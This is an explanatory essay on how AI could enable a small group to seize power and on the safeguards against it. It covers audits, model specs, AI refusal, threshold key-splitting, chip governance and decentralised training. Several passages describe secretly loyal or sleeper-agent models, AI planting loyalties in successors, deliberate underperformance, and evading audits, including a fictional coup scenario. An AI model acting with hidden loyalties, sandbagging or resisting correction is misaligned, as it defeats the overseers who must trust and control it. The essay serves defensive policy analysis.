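The claim that a group could keep control indefinitely is the least secure part of the argument. The AI systems would have to keep the same goals through many upgrades, and the group would have to avoid falling out and keep any foreign power from catching up. We have no past cases to judge these conditions by, because every earlier ruler depended on people. But even twenty years of such control would be a disaster for most people living under it, and AI would make it harder to end by removing the easiest ways people have had of getting rid of a bad ruler, such as a strike or an army that changes sides.

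### Three ways to gain command, and a safeguard for each

Forethought's report describes three risk factors. The most visible is *singular loyalty*, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group. This could happen without a plot. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. In another, an AI company's managers decide that its automated engineers should refuse only illegal instructions, because further ethical limits would slow the work, and the engineers would later carry out a harmful but lawful order.

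The proposed safeguard is a set of rules that the AI follows no matter who gives the orders. Developers would put these rules in a *model spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave, and in their government contracts. Forethought also wants governments to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The rules are hard to write because institutional leaders have legitimate authority, and a robot that questioned every order would be useless. Someone also has to decide in advance what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is.

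An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that secretly building it into a major model would be very difficult because of the technical work involved. It would become easier if AI did that work, since fewer engineers would be around to notice. A chief executive could have each generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next, until a system with that loyalty was running military equipment.

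Audits are the main defence here. Auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. The company's security would also have to hold against its own senior executives. If an army audits a system only when buying it, the audit may come too late, because disloyal AI inside the developer could already have spent months preparing the product to pass. Auditors also need tools roughly as good as the developer's and access to the model's internals, which they may not have if one company is far ahead.

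It also matters whom the auditors answer to. On 29 September 2026, the heads of large AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. An auditor who discovered that the chief executive had ordered a secret loyalty would therefore have to rely on the board to act. In 2023, nearly all of the OpenAI directors who tried to act against the company's chief executive lost their seats.

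The last risk factor is *exclusive access* to powerful capabilities. Rising costs could leave only a few projects able to compete, and a government might merge those into one. Access could also narrow within each project. In 2025, many employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. Companies will probably limit such access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, there may be no human researchers who need access.

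Forethought proposes sharing the most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. That would make a secret lead much harder to keep, but it would also mean letting people buy very dangerous models. A system that could help a parliament find holes in a president's cyber-defences could also help criminals. Forethought's version reduces this danger by limiting who gets access, but somebody then has to choose the recipients. Cotra also expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so even systems from different suppliers may share a flaw, and a *correlated failure* could disable or subvert all of them together.

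These risk factors reinforce one another. AI systems working as engineers that openly obey a chief executive can insert secret loyalties into other systems, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. A secretly loyal system can then deliberately underperform for everyone except its hidden master. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs the US government's only advanced AI project. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it plant a secret loyalty in every later system. No outside organisation has good enough AI to detect the loyalty, and Reeves eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House. A second project of similar ability might have spotted the problem, so the lack of one is a drawback to weigh against the security advantages of a single project.

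A leader who is moving to seize power could also remove many of the safeguards against it. Forethought accepts this but argues that no single leader controls some of them, such as government oversight of a company, and that many leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw an opportunity. It adds that even powerful people have reason to support strong protections now, while they don't know who will end up with the most power. That reason will weaken as soon as one of them has a clear lead.

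### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that someone solves the *alignment problem*, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the overall risk is roughly 12%, plus whatever risk there is in the other cases.

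Solving alignment would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it would also let a small group trust its AI workers. Davidson and his co-authors compare an AI takeover, in which misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself, with an AI-enabled coup, in which superhuman AI seizes power for the small group that controls it.

Heads of government figure in more than half of nonplus's 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI, and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a government can notice when one of its companies is growing too strong and step in. Cotra's essay instead emphasises companies overpowering nations. A reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was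 much more likely, with the executive branch deciding the AI's goals.

The figures are mostly judgement, because they combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The ranges around them are wide. Such numbers are fragile because few people can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one when nothing like the event has ever happened, and small differences in the inputs can change the result a lot. If a coup requires three steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has a 22% chance. At 50% per step, the total falls to 13%, and at 70% it rises to 34%.

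The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total, but it also assumes that governments would notice what a company was doing in time to stop it. Forethought's 2025 report explains how executives might hide what their internal models could do. If governments were easy to fool, the 8% would be too low. Giving governments much more power over AI companies would make the company route less likely, but it would also help a head of government who wanted to use one of those companies.

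### AI that refuses to help

If AI replaces soldiers who might have refused an order, one answer is to build AI that can refuse too. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and wants it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*'s online pages, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

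The constitution's short list of things Claude must never do also includes helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Most cases are less clear, and in those Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude should also give more weight to harms that would be hard to reverse. These judgements will sometimes be difficult, because "political freedom" and "legitimate authority" are both on Anthropic's long, unranked list of values that may conflict.

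OpenAI is warier of giving its models this kind of discretion. Its Model Spec ranks the instructions a model receives, with OpenAI's own rules above those of the businesses and people who use the model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be ruling on moral questions at a very broad level. The Model Spec does have "red-line principles", one of which says OpenAI will not allow people to use its models to erode participation in civic processes. Another says that, in products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI will not use hidden instructions to deliberately make the model less objective. These principles apply more clearly to rigging an election than to building a secret loyalty into the next model.

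Replacing many people with copies of one model can change the odds that someone refuses to join a coup. Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty go along is only 12%. If copies of a single model replace them, with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing but all deciding alike, the chance is 90%. The model would have to refuse 88% of the time to be as good a check as the twenty commanders. Developers might well achieve that, and a model that always refused would be more reliable than any officer corps. But anyone who found an argument that worked on one copy could use it on all of them. Human commanders aren't fully independent either, since each watches what the others do.

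### AI that follows the law

Under Cotra's other proposal, AI companies would have to build models that answer to the law rather than to the company. Forethought recommends something similar, and adds that AI systems doing AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security measures or insert secret loyalties. The law is an attractive standard because legislatures and courts have already written much of it, so a company doesn't have to invent its own morality. The table compares how three kinds of model would respond to the same orders.

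| Order | Model that obeys its commander | Model that also obeys the law | Model that also refuses illegitimate power grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president illegally orders robots to fire on peaceful protesters | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
| A chief executive orders a secret loyalty in the next model, and no law forbids it | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
| A captive parliament cancels elections, and the president orders arrests under the new law | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses, if it sees the law as illegitimate |
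| A newly elected president lawfully replaces many senior officials | Obeys | Obeys | Might wrongly refuse |

Requiring AI systems to obey the law would be most useful against a company executive, who can't make law. It would do less to stop a head of government with a compliant legislature. Fidesz rewrote Hungary's constitution by following the amendment procedure, and an AI civil service that strictly obeyed the law would have helped it do so. This gap matters more if heads of government are the larger danger, as nonplus believes.

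Even an honest model may be unable to determine whether an order is legal, because it lacks the facts or because two authorities each claim that the law is on their side. Forethought also expects military leaders to use AI to write legal justifications that would persuade other AI systems to support a coup. One possible rule would require the AI to stop and ask a court when authorities disagree. That would work for orders to replace officials or cancel an election, but not for orders to an army under attack.

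### Who can change the rules?

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and decides when to amend it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling such a document a constitution may obscure who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour. A country's constitution binds the government partly because the government can't rewrite it alone. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes how and when the constitution will change among its unresolved questions. Claude's constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic says it has some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution, and a government customer planning something illegitimate would presumably prefer one of those.

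Changing the text might not be necessary, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. A refusal therefore constrains only people who can't. Claude's refusal is a real obstacle for an ordinary user, but it may delay a company's chief executive by only a few weeks. Helpful-only models make that delay shorter, because they already exist and have few refusals to remove.

Cotra therefore pairs obedience to the law with internal controls that would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the model to do something different. She wants a third party to verify both. Refusals by current models could also help protect later models from such tampering. If AI systems do most of the work of training their successors and refuse to build in a secret loyalty, the chief executive will have to find people to do it. That would restore the old dependence on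 human cooperation, as long as the company still employs people who know how to do the training.

### Does refusal conflict with human control?

An AI system that can refuse its controllers is harder to control, which is a problem if the AI is wrong. It might mistake a lawful investigation for persecution, or someone might have trained it badly. Anthropic's answer is to let Claude act as a conscientious objector, which means it can decline a task and explain why. Claude should not resist by illegitimate means, such as lying, sabotaging the work, or trying to stop its legitimate controllers from shutting it down or retraining it.

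A model can refuse to help with a coup without resisting people's attempts to stop or modify it. Refusing withholds the model's own labour, but it does not stop others from going ahead or undo what they have done. The plotters can switch to another model or retrain this one. A model that also resisted retraining would be a stronger barrier to a coup, but it would be unaccountable, because people could not correct it if its judgement was bad.

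The word "legitimate" allows a position between these. A model required to obey only its legitimate controllers need not cooperate with a thief who has stolen its weights, or with an executive who is breaking the company's own rules. But it would have to detect such cases from within a conversation, where it usually can't verify who is giving the instructions and where a clever plotter would claim that the other side were the usurpers.

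For now, it is probably more dependable to let the AI refuse but not resist, and to rely on people to control retraining. If the chief executive needed approval from several people who answer to different institutions to alter the model, a refusal would force the plotters to ask those people for help, and any of them could raise the alarm.

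## How can authority be divided so that no one party can act alone?

A company could require its chief executive to get approval from several other people before anyone retrains a model. How much protection this gives depends on who those people are, how many must agree, and what the chief executive can still do without them.

Organisations divide authority in two main ways. *Separation of functions* assigns different parties to propose an action, approve it, carry it out and audit the result. *Threshold authorisation* gives *n* parties the same power and requires at least *k* of them to approve an action.

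### Separating functions

Suppose a research team proposes to retrain a model. A safety board approves the plan, the infrastructure team, which alone controls the machines, carries it out, and outside auditors check the records. A researcher who wants to insert a secret loyalty would have to deceive or recruit both the board and the auditors.

This arrangement fails if the infrastructure team can run something other than what the board approved. A *hash* helps prevent this. It is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The board can sign the hash of the training code and data, and the machines can block anything that doesn't match.

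*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a similar division among AI agents. Ruan uses the term "Logic Monopoly" for an agent that plans a task, performs it and grades the result. Under the proposal, separate branches would write the rules, do the work and judge the output before its release. But all three branches would run on the platform of the NetX Foundation, which employs Ruan and promotes its own token, so a flaw in the platform could affect all of them. And if every branch used copies of the same model, an input that caused an error in the work might well cause the judging branch to miss it.

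Separating functions also gives a veto to everyone whose step is necessary. Suppose an action needs a proposer, an approver and an executor, and each is independently 10% likely to be corrupt and 10% likely to block wrongly. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one blocks wrongly is 27%. A threshold, which requires a set number of parties to agree rather than all of them, lets designers choose a better balance between these two risks.

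### Splitting a key

A threshold that exists only in a company's rulebook won't stop someone who knows the password, but cryptography can make it much harder to bypass. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

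Shamir's replacement for the padlocks uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line that has height 7 at zero and a random slope, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one of its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can redraw the line and read its height at zero. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through that point could have any height at zero, so that holder can't work out the secret.

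For a threshold of three, the line becomes a parabola. In general, a threshold of *k* needs a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Every possible secret is then equally likely to somebody with *k* − 1 shares, and no amount of computing power changes that. With seven holders and a threshold of four, the holders can still recover the key after losing any three shares, and a thief who has copied three of the others learns nothing about it.

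The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new random curve through the same starting point. A thief who steals two shares before the change and two after it can't combine all four, because they come from different curves. A company can also give some people more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, a cheque needs three shares and the company's president has three, so the president can sign alone despite the threshold.

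A split key is also vulnerable when its holders use it. Shamir's cheque-signing device assembles a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it, so anyone who has secretly altered the device could keep the copy and sign alone from then on. Later *threshold signature* schemes never assemble the key. Each holder computes part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid one.

### The internet's root key

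One threshold scheme protects part of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers can check that an answer from the system is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures back to a single key for the *root zone*, the top level of the system. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this key.

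The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations not affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A different secret protects the backups, and recovering it takes five of seven shares. No person or organisation may ever hold the whole secret. The smartcards that activate the devices all use the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the protection comes from controlling who can reach the cards.

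The signing ceremony also divides tasks among several people. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an administrator follows a script while a witness records any departure from it. One person opens the safe that holds the credentials, another opens the safe that holds the devices, and an outside auditor attends. IANA tries to bring at least four officers in case one cannot take part. Ceremonies usually happen four times a year, and each typically authorises the working keys for a three-month period (IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*). One of the community representatives who attend says their presence helps maintain public trust (APNIC's *Signing the root in public*, 2025).

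ICANN has been able to change the key under joint custody. It switched to a new one on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN was still assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems.

The operator can bypass the officers in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the safe deposit boxes that hold the credentials if the officers cannot attend before the current signatures expire. If nobody can reach the secure sites, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere. They must film what they do. The threshold therefore protects much better against secret misuse than against an open decision by the operator. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option the US government considered in 2008, would have divided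 control further by having several organisations operate the root key, each with its own share.

### How many holders, and how independent?

Suppose seven people hold authority over an AI system. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and approving a harmful proposal, and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one. If they decide independently, the number of approvals required greatly affects how often harmful proposals pass and good ones fail.

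| Approvals needed | Chance of abuse | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The 52% figures come from 1 − 0.9⁷, the chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt or obstructive. Requiring four approvals makes abuse and deadlock equally unlikely. A designer who fears one more than the other can change the threshold. IANA's thresholds fit this pattern. It requires three officers for routine signing, where a failed ceremony would matter more, and five shares for recovering the backups, where theft would matter more.

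If there is also a 5% chance that one actor captures all seven holders, perhaps by threatening them or by secretly choosing them, the chance of abuse with a threshold of four rises from 0.27% to about 5.3% (5% plus 0.27% of the remaining 95%). Adding holders cannot solve this, because the actor captures them all together. With 101 holders and a threshold of 51, the chance of abuse would still be 5%. The holders' independence therefore matters more than their number. Keeping seven holders but cutting the chance of capture to 1% would reduce the chance of abuse to about 1.3%.

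Approvers can all fail for the same reason even if nobody intends harm. Seven directors may all rely on a briefing that the chief executive wrote, or ask copies of the same AI model whether a proposal is safe. Seven companies in one country may all receive the same secret government order. Choosing approvers from different kinds of institution reduces some of these shared causes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose checks and balances among the public, the state, businesses and AI systems themselves, but they acknowledge that their scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. In a dictatorship, approvers from all four groups might answer to the same ruler.

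### Which actions need approval?

A threshold sets how many people must agree, but someone has to decide which actions need their agreement. Shu and Wei's three boundaries for AI systems could settle this. An AI system may not make irreversible decisions by itself. It may not directly control critical resources, including capital accounts, privileged credentials, weapons and computing clusters. Its authority to expand its own permissions, abilities or number of copies may grow no faster than a small fixed rate unless outsiders approve.

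These boundaries are useful because they don't require anyone to prove that the AI is always right. Even a very reliable system becomes dangerous if it acts often enough. The agent described earlier, for example, had a 63% chance of causing an irreversible loss over 10,000 actions. A reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous actions would cut this to 9.5%. A second reviewer who independently catches 90% of the rest would cut it to 1%, but one who misses the same actions as the first would leave it at 9.5%.

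### Does the boundary theorem hold?

Shu and Wei also offer a "boundary stabilization theorem". They measure a party's control by multiplying how often it makes decisions, how much each one matters, how many places each one reaches, and what fraction take effect with no one else able to reverse them in practice. According to the theorem, if the three boundaries always hold, each AI system's control has an upper limit below the control of the most powerful human institution.

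According to the proof, the boundaries cap the AI's impact, reach and growth. But the resulting cap on the AI's control could still be higher than the human institution's control, which is never calculated. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 small insurance claims an hour. Each decision has an impact of 1 and affects one customer, and half take effect without any real review, so the AI's control is 500. The company's board makes one decision an hour, which has an impact of 100. That decision also reaches one place, and nobody else can reverse it, so the board's control is 100. The AI has five times as much control as the board without having crossed any of the boundaries.

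Shu and Wei's proof ends with the narrower claim that humans keep the most control over irreversible decisions, critical resources and expansion. This claim is much more plausible, but it is the nearly circular part of the theorem.

Even the cap is uncertain, because Shu and Wei limit how fast the AI's authority to expand itself can grow but not how large it can become. If that authority grew each month by 1% of its original level, it would double in a little over eight years and keep rising. A fixed ceiling would repair this part of the proof. The theorem also compares the human institution with one AI system at a time, so a thousand systems could together have more control than the institution even if none did alone.

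A single human ruler could also satisfy the theorem. If a president personally authorised every irreversible action, controlled every critical resource and approved every expansion of the AI, humans would keep the most control, but only one human would have it. Shu and Wei clearly want more than this, since they warn against releasing irreversible power from "a single opaque point", but none of their three conditions requires a second human. A threshold could add that requirement if the actions behind the boundaries needed approval from several independent people whom the president could not appoint or dismiss.

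### Weights, training runs and high-stakes actions

A developer can encrypt a model's weights and split the decryption key among several holders, so that neither a thief with the encrypted file nor an executive with one share can read the weights. This works well for backups and for models that nobody is using yet. It works less well for a model in service, because ordinary chips need the decrypted weights in memory all day, whereas the DNS root key is used only about four times a year. Whoever controls the machines running the model may be able to copy the weights without asking the key holders, who cannot retrieve an unencrypted copy once someone has it.

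Requiring several people to approve a high-stakes action is easier if the action passes through an institution that can refuse it. A bank could let an AI agent prepare payments but require two of three named people to sign any payment above $1 million. It would also need to limit the daily total, or the agent could avoid the signatures by sending a hundred payments of $10,000.

Training runs are usually controlled through the chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes chips that run only with a signed licence, which sets a computing budget and an expiry date. Whoever holds the signing key governs the chips, so the proposal treats custody of the key as a basic question of trust. A regulator could hold the key, or representatives of the affected groups could share it so that a minimum number of them must agree before a licence is signed.

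*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Four require an authority's approval before training, and four include kill switches. But requiring approval doesn't by itself divide power, since one official might be able to grant or refuse it.

### Chips that several governments control

A more ambitious proposal builds the threshold into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing a second processor, which can check claims about how people use the AI chip and can enforce rules on it. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

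*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such a group might operate. A few major states or blocs would each have a signing key, and the chips would accept new rules only if every member had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without current rules would lock itself, so every owner would have to install the latest ones. Requiring unanimity would prevent any one member from writing rules to favour itself, but it would also let the member most willing to take risks veto any rules stricter than it wanted.

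Combining unanimity with expiry would be dangerous on its own, because any bloc could lock all the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. With only three blocs, two could still collude to threaten the third. Letting a single bloc extend the rules would remove that threat, but a bloc could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could prove which rules they were running, but a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

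States could instead vote, with new rules needing *k* of *n* votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change, since the others might otherwise vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. Blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes (they write *n* − *k*, which is one too few). With seven votes and a threshold of five, a state would need three. If every major state had that many, the system would again require near-unanimity. But being able to outvote a state could be valuable if that state was trying to dominate the others.

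The most worrying case is that a state secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules. It could then veto any change that would free other states' chips, and joint control would help create the dominance it was supposed to prevent. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this might make shared rules unacceptable to important states. They expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable. Under such an agreement, chips would only provide evidence of how they had been used, and a state that caught another cheating could abandon the limits immediately.

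In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests a simpler mechanism for industrial AI chips. The chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed a permit each week. A permit would cover every chip or none, so the signers could not favour one country. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in a crisis.

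The same feature would let one body's mistake stop the chips worldwide. If each body independently failed to sign in 1% of weeks, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 79%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to 1.5%, but no body could then stop the chips alone. A grace period of a few weeks might be better, although it would also delay a deliberate shutdown.

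None of these chip schemes could take full effect soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Even a perfect chip could not enforce every useful rule. It might measure the size of a training run, but it could not detect whether a person uses a model's answer for legitimate chemistry or to poison someone.

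### Delay and emergencies

Joint approval takes time. The root key's operator must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. That is fast enough for work planned months ahead but would be far too slow for an AI system under attack. *Resourced Authority* deals with routine delay by having the holders sign a licence in advance. The chip then enforces the licence's limits without contacting anyone.

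Approving things in advance also gives up some control. In April 2020, IANA added a procedure for signing the root zone further ahead than usual, in case the Covid-19 pandemic kept people from travelling. The operator would store the extra signatures and release them as needed. This would keep the internet's address book working, but the officers would lose their chance to refuse during that period. AI licences involve the same trade-off. A one-year licence causes less delay than a one-week licence, but those who approve it must wait much longer to reconsider.

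In an emergency, the operator could be allowed to act alone as long as everyone finds out, which IANA ensures by requiring that the action be filmed. An AI company could let its security team install an urgent patch without the usual approvals, provided that the team kept the old version and the approvers reviewed the change within a few days. This rule would work poorly for irreversible actions, because reviewers could assign blame afterward but not undo the action. It may also make sense to require fewer people to halt a system than to restart it.

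An emergency power to act without approval could become routine if people find it convenient. The approvers could limit how often the operator uses it, or have it lapse after each use until they renew it. But an operator that runs the machines may be able to ignore these limits, so outsiders need some way to see what it is doing.

### Rubber stamps and blurred responsibility

Approvers may stop reading what they sign. If an AI agent sends one person 480 requests in an eight-hour day, that person has one minute for each. Asking six colleagues to review each request too won't help much if they are equally busy. Shu and Wei warn that a human who merely confirms a machine's proposals, with little time or information and no good alternative, has not kept control. They suggest measuring how often people override the machine.

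A low override rate is hard to interpret because it could mean careless reviewers or excellent proposals. An organisation could learn more by occasionally inserting a request that reviewers should refuse and counting how many approve it. It could also give approvers their own technical staff and require joint approval only for the few actions behind Shu and Wei's boundaries. Approvers who received only ten requests a week, for example, might read each one properly.

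Sharing a decision can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. Each of seven approvers may assume that the other six have checked the details, and after a disaster each can blame the others. Shu and Wei present a proof that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI makes more decisions, but the proof largely assumes this because it treats traceability as inversely proportional to the number of paths that could have led to a decision. The concern is still reasonable, and separation of functions partly addresses it. If one named person must certify that a training run is lawful and another must certify that its security is adequate, an investigator knows whom to ask about each.

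The choice of cryptography affects whether approvers can be identified. When holders reassemble a key with Shamir's method, the resulting signature does not show which of them took part. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each approver signs with a separate key, which leaves a record of who agreed. That record could deter careless approvals, but anyone who wants to bribe or threaten the approvers can also use it to identify them.

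## Can a model be trained and run without any party holding all of it?

Splitting the decryption key for a model's weights gives much less protection once the model is in use. Another approach is to split the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few layers and no participant has a usable copy to run, alter or sell.

Most projects that train models over the internet give every participant a full copy, so many owners share the work and each ends up with all the weights. This design and one in which no participant holds the whole model solve the same engineering problem, which is that ordinary training barely works outside a data centre.

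### Why training usually needs one cluster

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips. At each step of such a run, groups of chips average their *gradients*, the lists of small changes to the weights that each group has calculated from its share of the data. A gradient contains about one number for each weight in the model, and no group can begin the next step until the averaging is finished.

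Links inside a data centre carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, one exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. The training run needed around 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken about 5,000 years over home connections.

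Ordinary training software is also designed for machines that are alike and stay connected. One slow chip delays all the others, and one that drops out usually stops the run, which then restarts from a saved copy. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues note in *Agora* (2026) that the Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could replace a faulty chip and carry on, but when volunteers supply the machines, one may disconnect every few minutes and never return.

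### Full copies that synchronise rarely

One solution is to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo*, a method from 2023, every participant starts a round with the same weights and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data. It then reports how its weights have changed. The participants average these changes, apply the result to the starting weights and begin another round.

DiLoCo showed that participants could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication by a factor of 500. The loss grows as more participants join. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute to match a single cluster.

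*SparseLoCo* also makes each message smaller. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers, sends only the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to two bits. Another 12 bits give the number's position. A participant sends 14 bits for one number in 64 instead of 32 bits for every number, which shrinks the message by a factor of 146. The participant keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes that recur eventually add up to one large enough to send.

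*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters (weights) on 1.1 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. The participants trained alone for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run.

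The exchange may have needed faster connections than the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give as the download limit. By their compression figures, each update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 20 of them in 70 seconds would require about 4,500 megabits per second. The limit would make sense in megabytes, so they may have written the wrong unit.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. This comparison is only rough, because the two models learned from different data and Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Covenant-72B was still a large advance for training over the internet. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7%, where guessing gets 25%.

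Anyone with the hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, and a blockchain-based system rewarded them for useful work. But a *validator* decided which updates counted. It applied an update to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data, to catch people who copied someone else's work.

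The chips had many owners, but the training choices were much more centralised. The developers chose the training data and changed the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) partway through. The updates travelled through storage that Cloudflare hosts. Every participant held the weights, and the developers released them under an open licence, so secrecy was not a goal.

### Splitting the model by layers

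The other design gives each participant a *stage*, a few consecutive layers of the model, so a gaming computer can help train a model far too big for its memory. A passage of text enters the first stage as a list of numbers. Each stage transforms the numbers and passes them to the next, until the last stage predicts the text and measures the error. Corrections then travel back through the stages, and each participant adjusts only its own layers.

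Participants now have to send a large signal for every passage. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis Research trained this way, each token becomes 5,120 numbers. A passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical contributor's machine needed only about 0.3 seconds to process the passage.

Pluralis made the signals 100 times smaller by restricting what the layers can write. Locating an object in a room takes three numbers, but two are enough if everyone knows it is on the floor. Pluralis similarly requires every layer to write its output within the same subspace, which has about 51 dimensions out of 5,120. The sender transmits about 51 numbers per token, and the receiver reconstructs all 5,120 exactly, using a fixed part of the signal that both already have. The restriction leaves the model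 with 8.6 billion adjustable weights, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape.

Several machines hold each stage, in case one leaves. They train on different passages, so their weights drift apart. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their weights in the background, so they average each weight once every 400 steps.

In theory, larger models suit this design better. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the connection has more time to deliver each message. The advantage shrinks if a larger model also needs more stages, because each transfer between stages adds a delay.

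### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis tested the design in public from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Its Agora system trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens with the help of 330 contributor machines belonging to 176 operators. About 60 of these machines took part at any one time. Over the whole run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

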